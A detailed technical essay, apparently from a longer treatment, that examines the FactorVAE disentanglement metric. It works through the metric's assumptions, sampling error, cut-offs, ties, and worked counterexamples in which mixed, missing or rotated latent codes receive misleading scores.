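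A match can also be ambiguous even when it doesn't depend on which value is fixed. Mahon and colleagues describe a dimension that is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for yellow squares and blue circles. One can use it to guess either the colour or the shape with 75% accuracy. Its normalised variance is 0.75 whichever colour or shape is fixed, so each attribute explains a quarter of the variance. The remaining half is random, with no interaction between colour and shape.

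### The assumptions behind a match

A low normalised variance is good evidence that a dimension encodes a particular attribute only under several assumptions:

- The attributes are independent. If large objects are usually red, fixing the size also narrows the range of colours, and a dimension that encodes only colour will vary less. The law of total variance still holds, but the share no longer belongs to one attribute alone. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) notes that Sobol' indices are difficult to interpret when inputs depend on each other, and Kim and Mnih call their metric unsuitable for such data.
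- The list of attributes is complete, and the code captures all of them. If the lighting varies but is not on the list, a dimension that encodes lighting keeps its full variance in every batch and looks like noise. If the code ignores two of the listed attributes, fixing either one changes nothing, so the votes cannot tell them apart. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* uses this case to prove that a modular code can get a low score.
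- One can fix any attribute while the others keep varying. If every large object in the data is a cube, fixing the size to "large" also fixes the shape, and a dimension that encodes shape becomes constant. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that some datasets lack the necessary combinations.
- Each dimension depends on a single attribute. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, define modularity in this way: the encoder must act as a separate function on each attribute, so that changing one attribute leaves the parts of the code for the others untouched. If each part is a single dimension that captures its attribute, that attribute explains all of the dimension's variance and the others explain none. Information alone is not enough, since, as Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, observes, a code can keep both coordinates of a position as their sum and difference without giving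 either its own dimension.
- Variance is a fair summary of how widely a dimension's values are spread. If it is not, a dimension can be closely tied to an attribute without varying less when that attribute is fixed.
- The lowest normalised variance is meaningful whatever its size. A winner at 0.98 counts as much as a winner at 0.02.

### Variance as a summary of spread

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so an attribute can change the distribution of a dimension without changing its variance. Suppose a dimension is always exactly +1 or −1 for cubes, with equal probability, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for spheres. Fixing the shape does not lower the variance, yet a single value would usually be enough to tell a cube from a sphere.

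Angles cause a more practical problem. If a dimension records an object's orientation from 0° to 360° with an error of a few degrees, then for objects at exactly 0°, about half of the recorded values will be just above 0 and the rest just below 360. Their variance is about 180², or 32,400, compared with 360²/12, or 10,800, for orientations spread evenly over the circle. The normalised variance is therefore about 3 at this orientation, although it is close to 0 at most others and the dimension is accurate everywhere.

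Whether variance is the right measure is also disputed in sensitivity analysis. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) objects that a variance-based index can rate inputs as equally important regardless of their probability distributions, and proposes comparing the output's whole distribution before and after fixing an input. Puy and colleagues discuss a well-known counterexample, the ratio of two skewed variables. Its inventors tuned it so that both inputs have a total-order index of 0.5462, although one of them gives the output a much longer tail. Puy and colleagues find the tie reasonable, because variance-based methods define importance as the potential to reduce variance. This defence is weaker for matching dimensions with attributes, because there a fall in variance matters only as evidence of what a dimension encodes, and a change in the shape of the distribution would be evidence too.

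Normalisation cancels any rescaling of a dimension, but not a nonlinear transformation. Such a transformation stretches some parts of the range more than others, so it can change the batch variance and the overall variance by different factors.

For example, let z = 2f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are again independent and equal to ±1. The values of z are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Raising them to an odd power keeps them distinct and in the same order, so no information is lost:

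| Dimension | Its four values | Normalised variance, f₁ fixed | Normalised variance, f₂ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| z³ | −27, −1, 1, 27 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| z⁵ | −243, −1, 1, 243 | 0.496 | 0.504 |

The original dimension z appears to encode mainly f₁, while z⁵ appears to encode both attributes almost equally, but the mutual information with each attribute is the same in all three rows. Raising z to a power can also change a vote. If another dimension has a normalised variance of 0.30 when f₁ is fixed, it loses the vote to z but wins it against z³.

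This does not affect a dimension that depends on only one attribute. Such a dimension is constant whenever that attribute is fixed, and so is any function of it. Its normalised variance therefore stays at 0 however the encoder transforms it. Only mixed or noisy dimensions can gain or lose a match in this way.

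## Batch size, inactive dimensions and other settings

A batch contains only a sample of the images that share the fixed value, so each dimension's normalised variance is an estimate, and sampling error can change which dimension has the lowest variance and therefore gets the vote. How often this happens depends on the batch size, the number of dimensions and several details of the code.

### Sampling error in one batch

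If a dimension's values are roughly normal, a variance computed from L examples has a relative standard error of √(2/(L − 1)). This is 0.18 for a batch of 64 images, 0.14 for 100 and 0.10 for 200. A dimension unrelated to the fixed attribute has a true normalised variance of 1, but the estimate from a batch of 64 will often be near 0.85 or 1.15.

For other distributions the error is about √((κ − 1)/L), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a uniform one 1.8, so the error for a uniformly distributed dimension is 0.11 at L = 64. A dimension that equals 1 for one image in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of 98 and an error of 1.2 at the same L, so its batch variance is almost useless as an estimate.

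Kim and Mnih varied the batch size and the number of evaluation points on one randomly chosen β-VAE trained on dSprites, using ten random seeds for each combination. They concluded that their score was much less sensitive to its settings than the metric of Higgins and colleagues. This comparison is weak evidence that the score is robust, because the older metric kept rising for as long as its classifier trained. The test also covered only one model with a ten-dimensional code, so it doesn't establish what happens with weaker matches or wider codes.

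Carbonneau and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They built artificial codes by multiplying the attributes by random matrices in which about three quarters of the entries were zero. They then compared the score from the first 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples with the score from all 100,000. Even with 10,000 examples, they estimated a likely error of about ±0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 gap between Ansari and Soh's best FactorVAE run and Kim and Mnih's.

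A larger batch reduces the sampling noise in the variance estimates, but it can also raise the score of an unchanged code. In another simulation by Carbonneau and colleagues, eight attributes are each stored in their own dimension and blended with random noise. When the noise has a weight of 0.8 and the attribute 0.2, fixing the attribute lowers its dimension's variance by only 6%. By a rough calculation, the correct dimension then gets about a fifth of the votes with batches of 64 and about 70% with batches of 1,000.

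With dSprites, one can avoid sampling. Its five attributes have 113 values in total, and after encoding every image once, one can compute each dimension's exact normalised variance for each value. Each vote then goes to the dimension with the lowest variance, however small the margin, so a dimension at 0.98 always beats one at 0.99. In other datasets, far fewer images share an attribute value. Cars3D has 96 images of each car (4 elevations × 24 horizontal angles), fewer than the 100 that Kim and Mnih draw for one batch.

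### Codes with many dimensions

Kim and Mnih write that the number of latent dimensions "does not affect the metric", but their argument covers only the score of a random guess. Every extra dimension is another chance for a low variance to arise by luck. The table gives the typical lowest normalised variance among independent, normally distributed dimensions that have nothing to do with the fixed attribute:

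| Images per batch | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Suppose one further dimension does track the attribute, with a true normalised variance of 0.6. With batches of 64, it wins about 87% of the votes against nine unrelated dimensions but only about 25% against 999. Against 999, it wins about 53% with batches of 100 and 94% with batches of 200. The dimensions of a real code are usually correlated, so there are fewer independent competitors and the tracking dimension loses fewer votes.

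Votes lost in this way scatter over hundreds of rows of the vote table, so building and testing the table on the same votes inflates the score much more. With 800 votes and 1,000 dimensions that carry no information about five attributes, most rows receive one vote or none. If a row has only one vote, the majority rule always predicts that vote correctly when tested on it. Testing on the same 800 votes therefore gives a score of about 0.76, while fresh votes give 0.20. Even with 10,000 votes, reusing them gives about 0.37.

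More dimensions can also raise the score on held-out votes. Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*, applied the score to image encoders with 1,000-dimensional outputs. An untrained encoder of this width scored 0.614 on dSprites, close to many trained VAEs with ten dimensions. They attribute this to redundant parameters that mislead the classifier. Memorising votes cannot explain the score, because their evaluation used separate test votes.

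A more likely reason is that an untrained network's outputs still vary with the shape's position and size, and a table with 1,000 rows has room for a different winning dimension for each of the 113 attribute values. One dimension could win when the shape is at the far left and another when it is slightly further right. The majority rule would label both "horizontal position" and guess correctly, even if neither dimension tracked position across its whole range. For a wide embedding, the score of an untrained encoder of the same width is therefore a more useful baseline than 1/K.

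### Inactive dimensions and the cut-off

In a VAE, a dimension that has collapsed to the prior still has a mean that varies slightly from image to image. Normalisation enlarges this variation to the same scale as every other dimension's. If the mean has a variance of 0.0001 and happens to depend only on size, its normalised variance is 0 whenever size is fixed, so the metric selects that dimension. The decoder could hardly use it, because the encoder adds noise with a variance of about 1 during training. If the variation has no pattern, the dimension can still have the lowest normalised variance by chance.

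Kim and Mnih remove a dimension if the encoder's output distribution for it equals the prior, but they give no tolerance for this comparison. Locatello and colleagues describe a simpler rule, which removes a dimension if the variance of its means is below 0.05. In a VAE, this variance and the average noise variance σ² usually add up to about 1, so a dimension below the cut-off is at least 95% noise. A dimension above the cut-off can still encode none of the listed attributes.

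Encoders without a prior have no such scale. Many embedding models rescale every code to length 1, so the squares of its coordinates sum to 1 and the variances of all dimensions sum to at most 1. With 512 dimensions, the average variance is at most 0.002. No more than 20 dimensions can reach 0.05, and if the variance is spread evenly, none do. In that case disentanglement_lib returns a score of 0. This is easy to recognise as an artefact, since even guessing gives about 1/K, but a score computed from only the few dimensions that reach 0.05 would look normal.

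The library's code also differs from the published description by taking the square root of each variance before comparing it with the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 therefore removes dimensions with a *standard deviation* below 0.05, or a variance below 0.0025, which is 20 times lower than the paper's cutoff. In the unit-length example, up to 400 of the 512 dimensions could survive, although a dimension with average variance would still be removed. If the user sets no threshold, the default is 0 and the function removes nothing. The output labelled as the number of active dimensions is actually the total number of dimensions, because the code reports the length of the list of keep-or-remove flags, so users can't tell from it whether any dimensions were removed.

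A cut-off relative to the average variance of the dimensions, such as 5% of it, would at least not be affected by rescaling the whole code. *ARD-VAE* (2025) proposes a statistical way to find the relevant dimensions of a VAE. It contrasts this with two earlier methods that learn which dimensions to mask, both of which add a term to the training loss and introduce new settings to tune.

### Encoder means and sampled codes

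One can draw a random code from the distribution that the encoder outputs for each image, instead of using the mean. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) describes the vote this way, as the dimension with the lowest variance under the encoder's distribution.

Sampling adds the noise variance σ² to both the batch variance and the overall variance. Suppose a dimension's mean depends only on size and has a variance of 0.3 over the dataset, and the noise variance is 0.7. When size is fixed, the dimension's normalised variance is 0 if computed from means and 0.7 if computed from samples. The value from samples is barely below 0.74, which is typically the lowest normalised variance among ten unrelated dimensions in a batch of 64.

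The usual cut-off of 0.05 also fails for sampled codes. A collapsed dimension has a variance of almost 0 in the means but about 1 in the samples, so the cut-off keeps it.

The sampled codes and the mean codes can also differ in total correlation, which is zero when the latent dimensions are independent. Locatello and colleagues found that as they increased β in β-VAE, total correlation fell for the samples but rose substantially for the means. So a penalty that makes the sampled dimensions more independent may not do the same for the means used in the score.

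### Binning continuous attributes

If an attribute is continuous, such as temperature, few examples share exactly the same value, so one has to divide its range into bins and treat all examples in a bin as having the same value. Carbonneau and colleagues note that bins group unlike examples together if they are too coarse and contain too few examples if they are too fine. They say they know of no procedure for finding the balance.

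The number of bins has rough lower and upper limits. If a dimension is a perfect linear copy of an evenly distributed attribute, its normalised variance within each of B equal bins is 1/B², which is 0.25 for two bins but only 0.01 for ten. At 64 examples per bin, 20,000 examples can fill at most 312 bins, and 1,000 can fill at most 15.

Ten bins are not always enough, however. A dimension that depends on one attribute alone is certain to have zero variance only if that attribute is fixed exactly. Carbonneau and colleagues tested codes in which each dimension is a steadily increasing function of one attribute, flat in the middle and steep at both ends. For their steepest curve, the normalised variance works out at about 2.9 in each of the two outer bins and below 0.01 in the bins next to them. In those two of the ten bins, the correct dimension will therefore usually not have the lowest variance,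 even though it determines the attribute perfectly. Their summary lists the score among the metrics that fail on nonlinear relationships. Narrower bins at the ends would help, but choosing them requires knowing the shape of the curve.

### Ties and sparse codes

Two dimensions can tie exactly for the lowest variance, for instance if both are constant whenever size is fixed. NumPy's `argmin` returns the first of the tied entries, so if two dimensions are identical copies, the one with the lower index gets every vote. This doesn't affect the score, but a reader of the vote table could wrongly conclude that only one of them encodes size.

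The majority rule also resolves ties by taking the first entry. A row without votes contains only zeros, so the rule returns the first attribute. On dSprites, disentanglement_lib would assign "shape" to every dimension that never won. The library also numbers each winner by its position among the dimensions that passed the cut-off. If it removed dimension 2, the votes for dimension 3 appear under the number 2, and anyone who uses the table to label dimensions has to convert the numbers back.

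Ties are a serious problem for *sparse autoencoders*, which represent the internal activity of a neural network as a code with thousands of dimensions, only a few of which are non-zero for any one input. A dimension that is non-zero for 1% of inputs has a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of being zero throughout a batch of 64, which makes its variance in that batch exactly 0. In a code with 10,000 such dimensions, about 5,300 would tie for the lowest variance. If their activity is unrelated to the fixed attribute, the first five dimensions in the list would get about 98% of the votes just because of their position.

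Dimensions that are always zero ("dead" dimensions) cause a further error. Their normalised variance is 0 divided by 0, which NumPy records as "not a number", and its minimum function returns the first such entry. With the library's default threshold of 0, one dead dimension would be selected in every vote and reduce the score to chance. Removing dead dimensions fixes this error, but the ties remain unless one uses much larger batches or a measure other than variance.

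### Settings to report

Someone who wants to reproduce a score or a match needs to know:

- whether the code consists of encoder means or samples, and how many dimensions it had before and after the removal of inactive ones
- the cut-off, whether it applies to the variance or the standard deviation, and the average variance per dimension
- the batch size, whether a batch can contain the same example twice, and the number of examples behind the overall variances
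- the number of votes in the table, the number of test votes, and whether the two sets are separate
- the bin edges for every continuous attribute, and the number of examples in the smallest bin
- the rule for ties, and how often ties occurred
- the software version and any settings that differ from its defaults
- the mean and standard deviation over several evaluations of the same trained model, as Carbonneau and colleagues recommend, kept separate from the variation between training runs.

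## Mixed dimensions that receive a perfect score

A code can score a perfect 1 even when every latent dimension mixes every attribute. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke proved this in *How Not to Measure Disentanglement* with an example small enough to check by hand. Choosing the metric's settings carefully does not prevent this failure, because it occurs even when sampling error never changes a vote.

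### Three attributes in three mixed dimensions

The example has three attributes, z₁, z₂ and z₃, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. (The letter z stands for attributes here, not for latent dimensions as in the earlier formulas.) Each latent dimension is a weighted sum of all three:

c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

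Sepliarskaia and colleagues generated 10,000 votes from batches of 128 and obtained a score of 1.

The variance of c₁ is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.66. Fixing z₁ removes 0.25 and leaves 0.41, so the normalised variance is 0.41 / 0.66 = 0.621. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Dimension | z₁ fixed | z₂ fixed | z₃ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | **0.621** | 0.758 | 0.621 |
| c₂ | 0.758 | **0.621** | 0.621 |
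| c₃ | 0.765 | 0.765 | **0.471** |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. Each attribute has a different winner, so the majority vote always guesses correctly.

The winning dimensions still vary considerably when their factor is fixed. In c₁, z₁ explains 38% of the variance, z₃ another 38% and z₂ the remaining 24%. If z₁ is an object's size and z₃ its brightness, raising brightness by one standard deviation moves c₁ as far as raising size by one standard deviation. Anyone who labelled c₁ "size" because of the votes would mistake changes in brightness for changes in size.

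This code is neither modular nor compact, since every dimension depends on three attributes and every attribute affects three dimensions. The dimensions are almost copies of each other, with a correlation of about 0.985 between any two. The code is explicit, however, because a linear formula recovers each attribute exactly. For example, with rounded coefficients, z₁ = 7.14c₁ − 2.86c₂ − 3.57c₃.

According to *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), a high score means that fixing an attribute "reliably makes one latent dimension remain stable while the others vary". In the example, the same dimension reliably has the lowest normalized variance when an attribute is fixed, but it is not stable. Fixing z₁ lowers the standard deviation of c₁ by only 21%.

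### The best dimension and the best attribute

The columns of the table of normalised variances determine the votes, but a dimension's row shows which attribute it mainly encodes. In the row for c₁, z₁ and z₃ tie, so c₁ has no main attribute, even though it is the best dimension for z₁.

A small change turns the tie into an outright contradiction. Raise the weight of z₃ in c₁ and c₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave c₃ as it is. The attributes then explain these shares of each dimension's variance:

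| Dimension | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| c₂ | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| c₃ | 24% | 24% | 53% |

All three dimensions now mostly encode z₃. The largest shares in the columns are still 32% for c₁, 32% for c₂ and 53% for c₃, so the votes still match z₁ to c₁, z₂ to c₂ and z₃ to c₃. With batches of 128, the score is still 1. The votes label c₁ as "z₁" because it responds more to z₁ than c₂ and c₃ do, even though c₁ mostly encodes z₃.

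### Why small batches do not expose the mixing

The values 0.621 and 0.758 are close enough that sampling error would change some of these votes if the errors of the three dimensions were independent. A variance estimated from 128 normally distributed values has a relative standard error of about 13%. With independent errors of that size, c₁ would lose about a fifth of the batches with a fixed z₁, and the overall score would be about 0.83.

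The errors are not independent, because fixing z₁ leaves all three dimensions depending on the same two attributes:

c₁ = constant + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₂ = constant + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₃ = constant + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

The correlation between c₁ and either competing dimension is now above 0.99. If a batch contains unusually similar values of z₂ and z₃, all three variances fall together and their order stays the same. Even batches of ten examples would give a score of about 0.99.

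The mixture can be far more even than in the original example and still score perfectly, so a perfect score guarantees no minimum margin between the winning dimension and the others. If each dimension is the sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃ plus one hundredth of its own attribute, each attribute explains 33.8% of the variance in its winning dimension and 33.1% in each of the others. The winning dimension still gets virtually every vote in batches of 128, because the dimensions differ so little that the sampling error in their comparison shrinks along with the gap.

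This cancellation depends on the dimensions having little noise of their own. If each dimension in the original example also had independent noise with a variance of 0.1, about 13% of its total variance, the score for batches of 128 would fall to roughly 0.92. Larger batches would raise the score back towards 1, even though the dimensions would be just as mixed.

### Mixed dimensions that never win

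The score also ignores every dimension that never wins a vote. Cao and colleagues construct a code for two independent attributes, each equal to 0 or 1. The first two dimensions each copy a different attribute, and every other dimension is the average of the two attributes. With 1,000 dimensions, 998 are mixed, yet the score is 1 because the first two win all the votes. The score is therefore misleading as a measure of the whole code, although this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find a dimension for each attribute.

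In another code from Cao and colleagues, every dimension mixes the two attributes. The first two dimensions weight the attributes by 1/3 and 2/3, in opposite orders, and the rest are again averages. Fixing an attribute gives a normalised variance of 0.2 in the dimension where it has the larger weight, 0.5 in the averages and 0.8 in the remaining dimension. Each attribute therefore has a different dimension with the lowest variance, and the score is again 1. They call a mixed dimension with the lowest variance a "lucky dimension" and argue that codes with more dimensions are more likely to contain one.

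Whether these two winning dimensions are badly mixed depends on the measure. One attribute explains 80% of each dimension's variance, which looks like a good match. But the four combinations of attribute values produce four different values of the dimension (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so either dimension alone determines both attributes exactly. Cao and colleagues propose a metric, MED, based on how evenly a dimension's mutual information is spread over the attributes. They report a MED of 0.307 for this code, which comes from using natural logarithms. With logarithms whose base is the number of attributes, as in the formula they give for this type of score, it would be 0, the lowest possible value.

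### Two requirements for a metric

Sepliarskaia and colleagues require a metric to give a high score to every code that has the property it is meant to measure, and a low score to every code that lacks it. They take the FactorVAE score to be a measure of modularity and conclude that it meets neither requirement. It fails the second because the three mixed dimensions are not modular but receive a perfect score. It fails the first because a modular code that ignores two attributes does not receive a high score, as the votes do not distinguish those attributes.

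The requirements are strict, and Kim and Mnih offered their score only as a way to compare algorithms on simple synthetic data with independent attributes. They argued that if a code is perfectly disentangled, the dimension for the fixed attribute has zero variance. A code with a clean dimension for every attribute therefore scores 1, so a low score is good evidence that the code falls short of this ideal, but it does not show how. The counterexample refutes only the reverse inference, from a high score to a clean code, which their argument does not make.

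It is also an unlikely result for the model Kim and Mnih were testing. FactorVAE penalises total correlation, which is about 3.7 nats for the three mixed dimensions (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). However, researchers also compute the score for encoders trained without such a penalty. Kim and Mnih also hoped that a reliable metric based on known attributes could be a "gold standard" for judging metrics that don't use them. The counterexample is a serious objection to that use, because a metric that correctly gave the mixed code a low score would appear to be wrong.

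### Later criticism

Mahon and colleagues object that common metrics match each attribute separately, so one dimension can be matched to two attributes. In a β-TCVAE trained on 3D Shapes, this procedure matched both size and a colour to the same dimension. They instead choose all the matches at once, maximising the total mutual information while allowing no two attributes to share a dimension.

This correction would not change the result for the three mixed dimensions, since their winners are already distinct. A second proposal by Mahon and colleagues, *single-neuron classification*, would expose the problem by testing how accurately the matched dimension alone predicts the attribute's value, corrected for chance. In the counterexample, c₁ alone explains only 38% of the variance of z₁, while the whole code explains all of it. Their knockout test, which removes the matched dimension, would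 still make the match look good, because the other two dimensions explain only 24% of the variance of z₁ and removing c₁ therefore causes a large loss.

Their results suggest that weak matches are common in trained models too. For a β-VAE on dSprites, the matched dimensions averaged 25% accuracy on single-neuron classification, while a network that received the whole code reached 89%. Mixing may explain this gap, but the gap would also appear if the code spread an attribute over several dimensions.

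Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, criticise the score for ignoring how strongly a dimension and an attribute are related. In one test, each of six dimensions starts as a copy of one attribute and gradually takes on more of the next. The score did not reflect this mixing, as expected from the variance shares. When the weights reach 0.6 and 0.4, the original attribute still explains 69% of the dimension's variance and the added one 31%, so the dimension is still matched to the original.

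They also report scores of 0.55 to 0.67 for codes with low modularity and consider these too high. This evidence is weaker because the test had only two attributes. Guessing alone gives 0.5, so the scores are only 10% to 34% of the way from chance to perfect. Correcting for chance would answer much of this complaint, but the counterexample would still score 1.

### Using the size of the decline

The simplest remedy is to report the average variance decline for every pair of dimension and attribute, and to compare the values both across dimensions and across attributes. In the original example, the decline for z₁ is 0.38 in c₁ and at most 0.24 in any other dimension, a margin of 0.14. But c₁ has the same decline for z₃ as for z₁, so the margin between those attributes is 0. Only the second comparison reveals the mixing, so a rule for accepting matches needs to include both.

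Several metrics turn the comparison along the row into a score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, another version of the counterexample paper, proposes 3CharM, which subtracts a dimension's second-highest mutual information with an attribute from its highest. The difference is 0 for c₁ and c₂, and 0.24 nats for c₃. It is also 0 for any dimension where attributes tie for the highest mutual information, however many tie, because it uses only the top two.

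Julka and colleagues also take the other attributes into account. Their measure of *exclusivity* is a dimension's highest value minus the root mean square of its values for all other attributes. They calculate it from mutual information, but it can also be calculated from variance shares, which give 0.38 − 0.32 = 0.06 for c₁ and 0.53 − 0.24 = 0.29 for c₃. A dimension that depends on only one attribute would get 1.

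Another metric measures the variance that remains in each dimension after fixing its matched attribute. Zhang and Sugiyama derive it from their definition of modularity and prove that the total is zero only for a modular code. For the three mixed dimensions, the total is 0.41 + 0.41 + 0.32 = 1.14, which becomes a score of 0.32 under their conversion e⁻ˣ. The guarantee applies only to a perfect result, since the metric does not normalise the variances. Dividing every dimension by 10 would reduce the total to 0.0114 and raise the score to 0.99, though the code would be just as mixed. Dividing each remaining variance by the dimension's overall variance, as the FactorVAE score does, would prevent this.

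Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, look at changes in a dimension's average value instead of its variance. They hold the matched attribute fixed, set the other attributes to new values, and measure how far the average moves. With z₁ held at 0, setting both z₂ and z₃ to 2 moves the average of c₁ from 0 to 1.8, more than twice the standard deviation of c₁.

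## Attributes that are missing, split across dimensions or rotated off the axes

Each vote selects one dimension, even when the fixed attribute has no dimension of its own. The attribute may be missing from the code, split across several dimensions, or rotated so that it lies along a direction between the axes. The vote works well for split attributes but fails for rotated ones, and it can give a code a higher score for leaving an attribute out.

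### A false match for a missing attribute

Suppose a dataset has labels for colour, size and angle. Dimension 1 encodes colour and dimension 2 encodes size. Dimension 3 follows the lighting, which varies from image to image but has no label, and nothing in the code depends on the angle. Fixing the angle therefore lowers no dimension's variance. Sampling error picks the winner, and each dimension gets about a third of the angle votes:

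| Winning dimension | Colour | Size | Angle | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (colour) | 300 | 0 | 100 | Colour |
| 2 (size) | 0 | 300 | 100 | Size |
| 3 (lighting) | 0 | 0 | 100 | Angle |

The score is 700/900, or 0.78. Dimension 3 never has the lowest normalised variance when colour or size is fixed, because that of dimension 1 or 2 is then near 0. All of its votes come from angle batches, so the majority rule labels it "angle". Its row looks like the cleanest in the table, although the dimension is unrelated to the angle.

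Without dimension 3, the other two would share the angle votes and keep their labels, and the score would be 600/900, or 0.67. Adding a dimension that encodes none of the labelled attributes thus raises the score by 0.11. Dimension 3 wins only when neither colour nor size is fixed, so the fixed attribute must be the angle. A stronger form of this elimination let the older metric reach 100% with one attribute missing.

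The effect grows with the number of such dimensions. If a code captures all but one of K attributes, each in its own dimension, and has m further dimensions that follow unlabelled properties, the expected score is

[K − 1 + m/(K − 1 + m)] / K

For three attributes, this gives 0.78 with one unlabelled dimension, 0.93 with eight and 0.97 with 18. A code with 20 dimensions can therefore score close to perfect while ignoring one of three attributes. Ignoring two lowers the score more, because the unlabelled dimensions are selected equally often for both and the majority rule can match each dimension to only one of them. The expected score of a code that ignores q attributes cannot exceed (K − q + 1)/K, however many unlabelled dimensions it has.

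These figures assume all dimensions have similarly shaped distributions. If dimensions 1 and 2 are uniformly distributed and dimension 3 is normal, its batch variance fluctuates more than theirs, and it gets nearly 40% of the angle votes in batches of 64.

The false match is visible in the angle column, where the votes are spread evenly over all the dimensions, including those that clearly belong to other attributes. In the earlier example with 800 votes, the angle column had counts of 80, 86 and 100. If all three dimensions were equally likely to win, a chi-squared test would find counts at least this uneven about 30% of the time. The apparent match between dimension 3 and angle could therefore come from a code that contains no information about the angle. The average variance decline would show whether it does, since the decline is close to 0 for a false match of this kind.

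Missing labels do not always have this effect. *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (2024) introduced EncDiff, which trains an encoder together with a diffusion model, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. On Cars3D, EncDiff scored 0.773 and the earlier model DisDiff scored 0.976. However, swapping parts of the code between images suggested that EncDiff separated the attributes better. The paper calls the Cars3D scores unreliable because the labels do not include colour and shape.

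But Cars3D does label each car's identity, and a car keeps its colour and shape in all 96 of its images. When the identity is fixed, any dimension that encodes only colour or only shape is therefore constant. The majority rule would label all such dimensions "identity" without lowering the score, so the missing colour and shape labels alone do not explain why EncDiff scored lower.

### Attributes split over several dimensions

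If a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, both dimensions are constant when the angle is fixed, so both have a normalised variance of 0. In practice the encoder makes small errors, and the vote goes to whichever dimension has the lower variance at that angle. Small errors in the angle barely change the sine near 90° and 270°, so the sine gets the votes there, and the cosine gets them near 0° and 180°. Over all angles, each dimension gets about half of the votes. The majority rule labels both dimensions "angle", so the split does not lower the score.

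The votes for a split attribute go only to the dimensions that encode it, whereas those for a missing attribute also go to dimensions that encode other attributes. But the table does not show whether each winning dimension is sufficient alone. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* describes a code for rectangles that stores the length x as x and x², and the width y as y and y³. Either length dimension is enough to recover the length, since lengths are positive. If a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, neither dimension is enough, because a sine of 0.5 could mean 30° or 150° and a cosine of 0.5 could mean 60° or 300°. Both codes score 1, but keeping only the dimension with the most angle votes would make such pairs of angles indistinguishable.

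Ridgeway and Mozer's argument for splitting an angle also applies to hue, which is cyclic too. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, arranged 40 learned example images in a row so that neighbours had similar hues. Two almost identical hues at the ends of the colour scale were 39 steps apart. Joining the ends of the row into a ring reduced the distance to 1.

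They also trained a β-VAE on images that varied only in hue and scale. It used two latent dimensions for hue, one of which removed 67% of the uncertainty about hue and the other 58%. Traversing the more informative dimension always changed the hue from green–cyan to red–magenta, but it passed through yellow and orange for some starting images and through blue and purple for others. The cosine of hue behaves the same way, since it takes each intermediate value once on either side of the color circle. With hue divided into ten bins, a noise-free cosine would remove 70% of the uncertainty, close to the measured 67%.

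### Orientation in dSprites

In dSprites, an ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn, whereas a heart needs a full turn. A square at 0° and a square at 90° have different orientation labels but identical images, so no encoder can tell them apart.

This limits what a dimension for orientation can record. Suppose a dimension depends only on the orientation label, in the same way for all three shapes. It must have the same value for a square at 0° and at 90°, so it must also have the same value for a heart at those two angles, even though the two hearts look different. Such a dimension can therefore record orientation only up to a quarter turn. To record the full orientation of a heart, the code needs at least one dimension that also depends on shape.

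An idealised encoder could capture everything visible about orientation in two dimensions. One equals cos θ for hearts, cos 2θ for ellipses and cos 4θ for squares, and the other equals the corresponding sines. Each dimension has an overall variance of 1/2. Fixing θ leaves an average variance of 1/3, because the values still differ between shapes, so the average normalised variance is 0.67. Orientation alone explains only a third of the variance, shape alone explains none, and their interaction explains the other two thirds.

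The result also varies with the angle. At 0° the cosine dimension equals 1 for every shape, so its normalised variance is 0. At 90° it equals 0, −1 and 1 for the three shapes, and its normalised variance is 1.33. A small variance decline for orientation on dSprites is therefore partly due to the labels and would occur even if the encoder missed nothing.

Trained models can do considerably worse than this ideal. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites and scored it using mutual information with ten bins. It scored 0.82 for modularity and 0.88 for compactness. They then evaluated the same model on images in which only scale and orientation varied. Only one latent dimension was active, and it encoded scale. They suggest that the shapes' different symmetries cause the difficulty, but they did not test this. The scores for this pair of attributes are also rough because the subset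 had just 240 images.

### Codes rotated off the axes

Let f₁ and f₂ be independent attributes with variance 1, and let the code be

z₁ = (f₁ + f₂) / √2
z₂ = (f₁ − f₂) / √2

Both dimensions have variance 1, and fixing either attribute reduces both normalised variances to 0.5.

Larger batches do not break this tie. With f₁ fixed, z₁ is a constant plus f₂/√2 and z₂ is a constant minus f₂/√2, so the two variances are equal in every batch. Only errors in the estimated overall variances separate the dimensions, and the one with the larger estimate gets every vote for both attributes. The score is 0.5, chance level for two attributes, even though both can be recovered exactly from the code, as f₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and f₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

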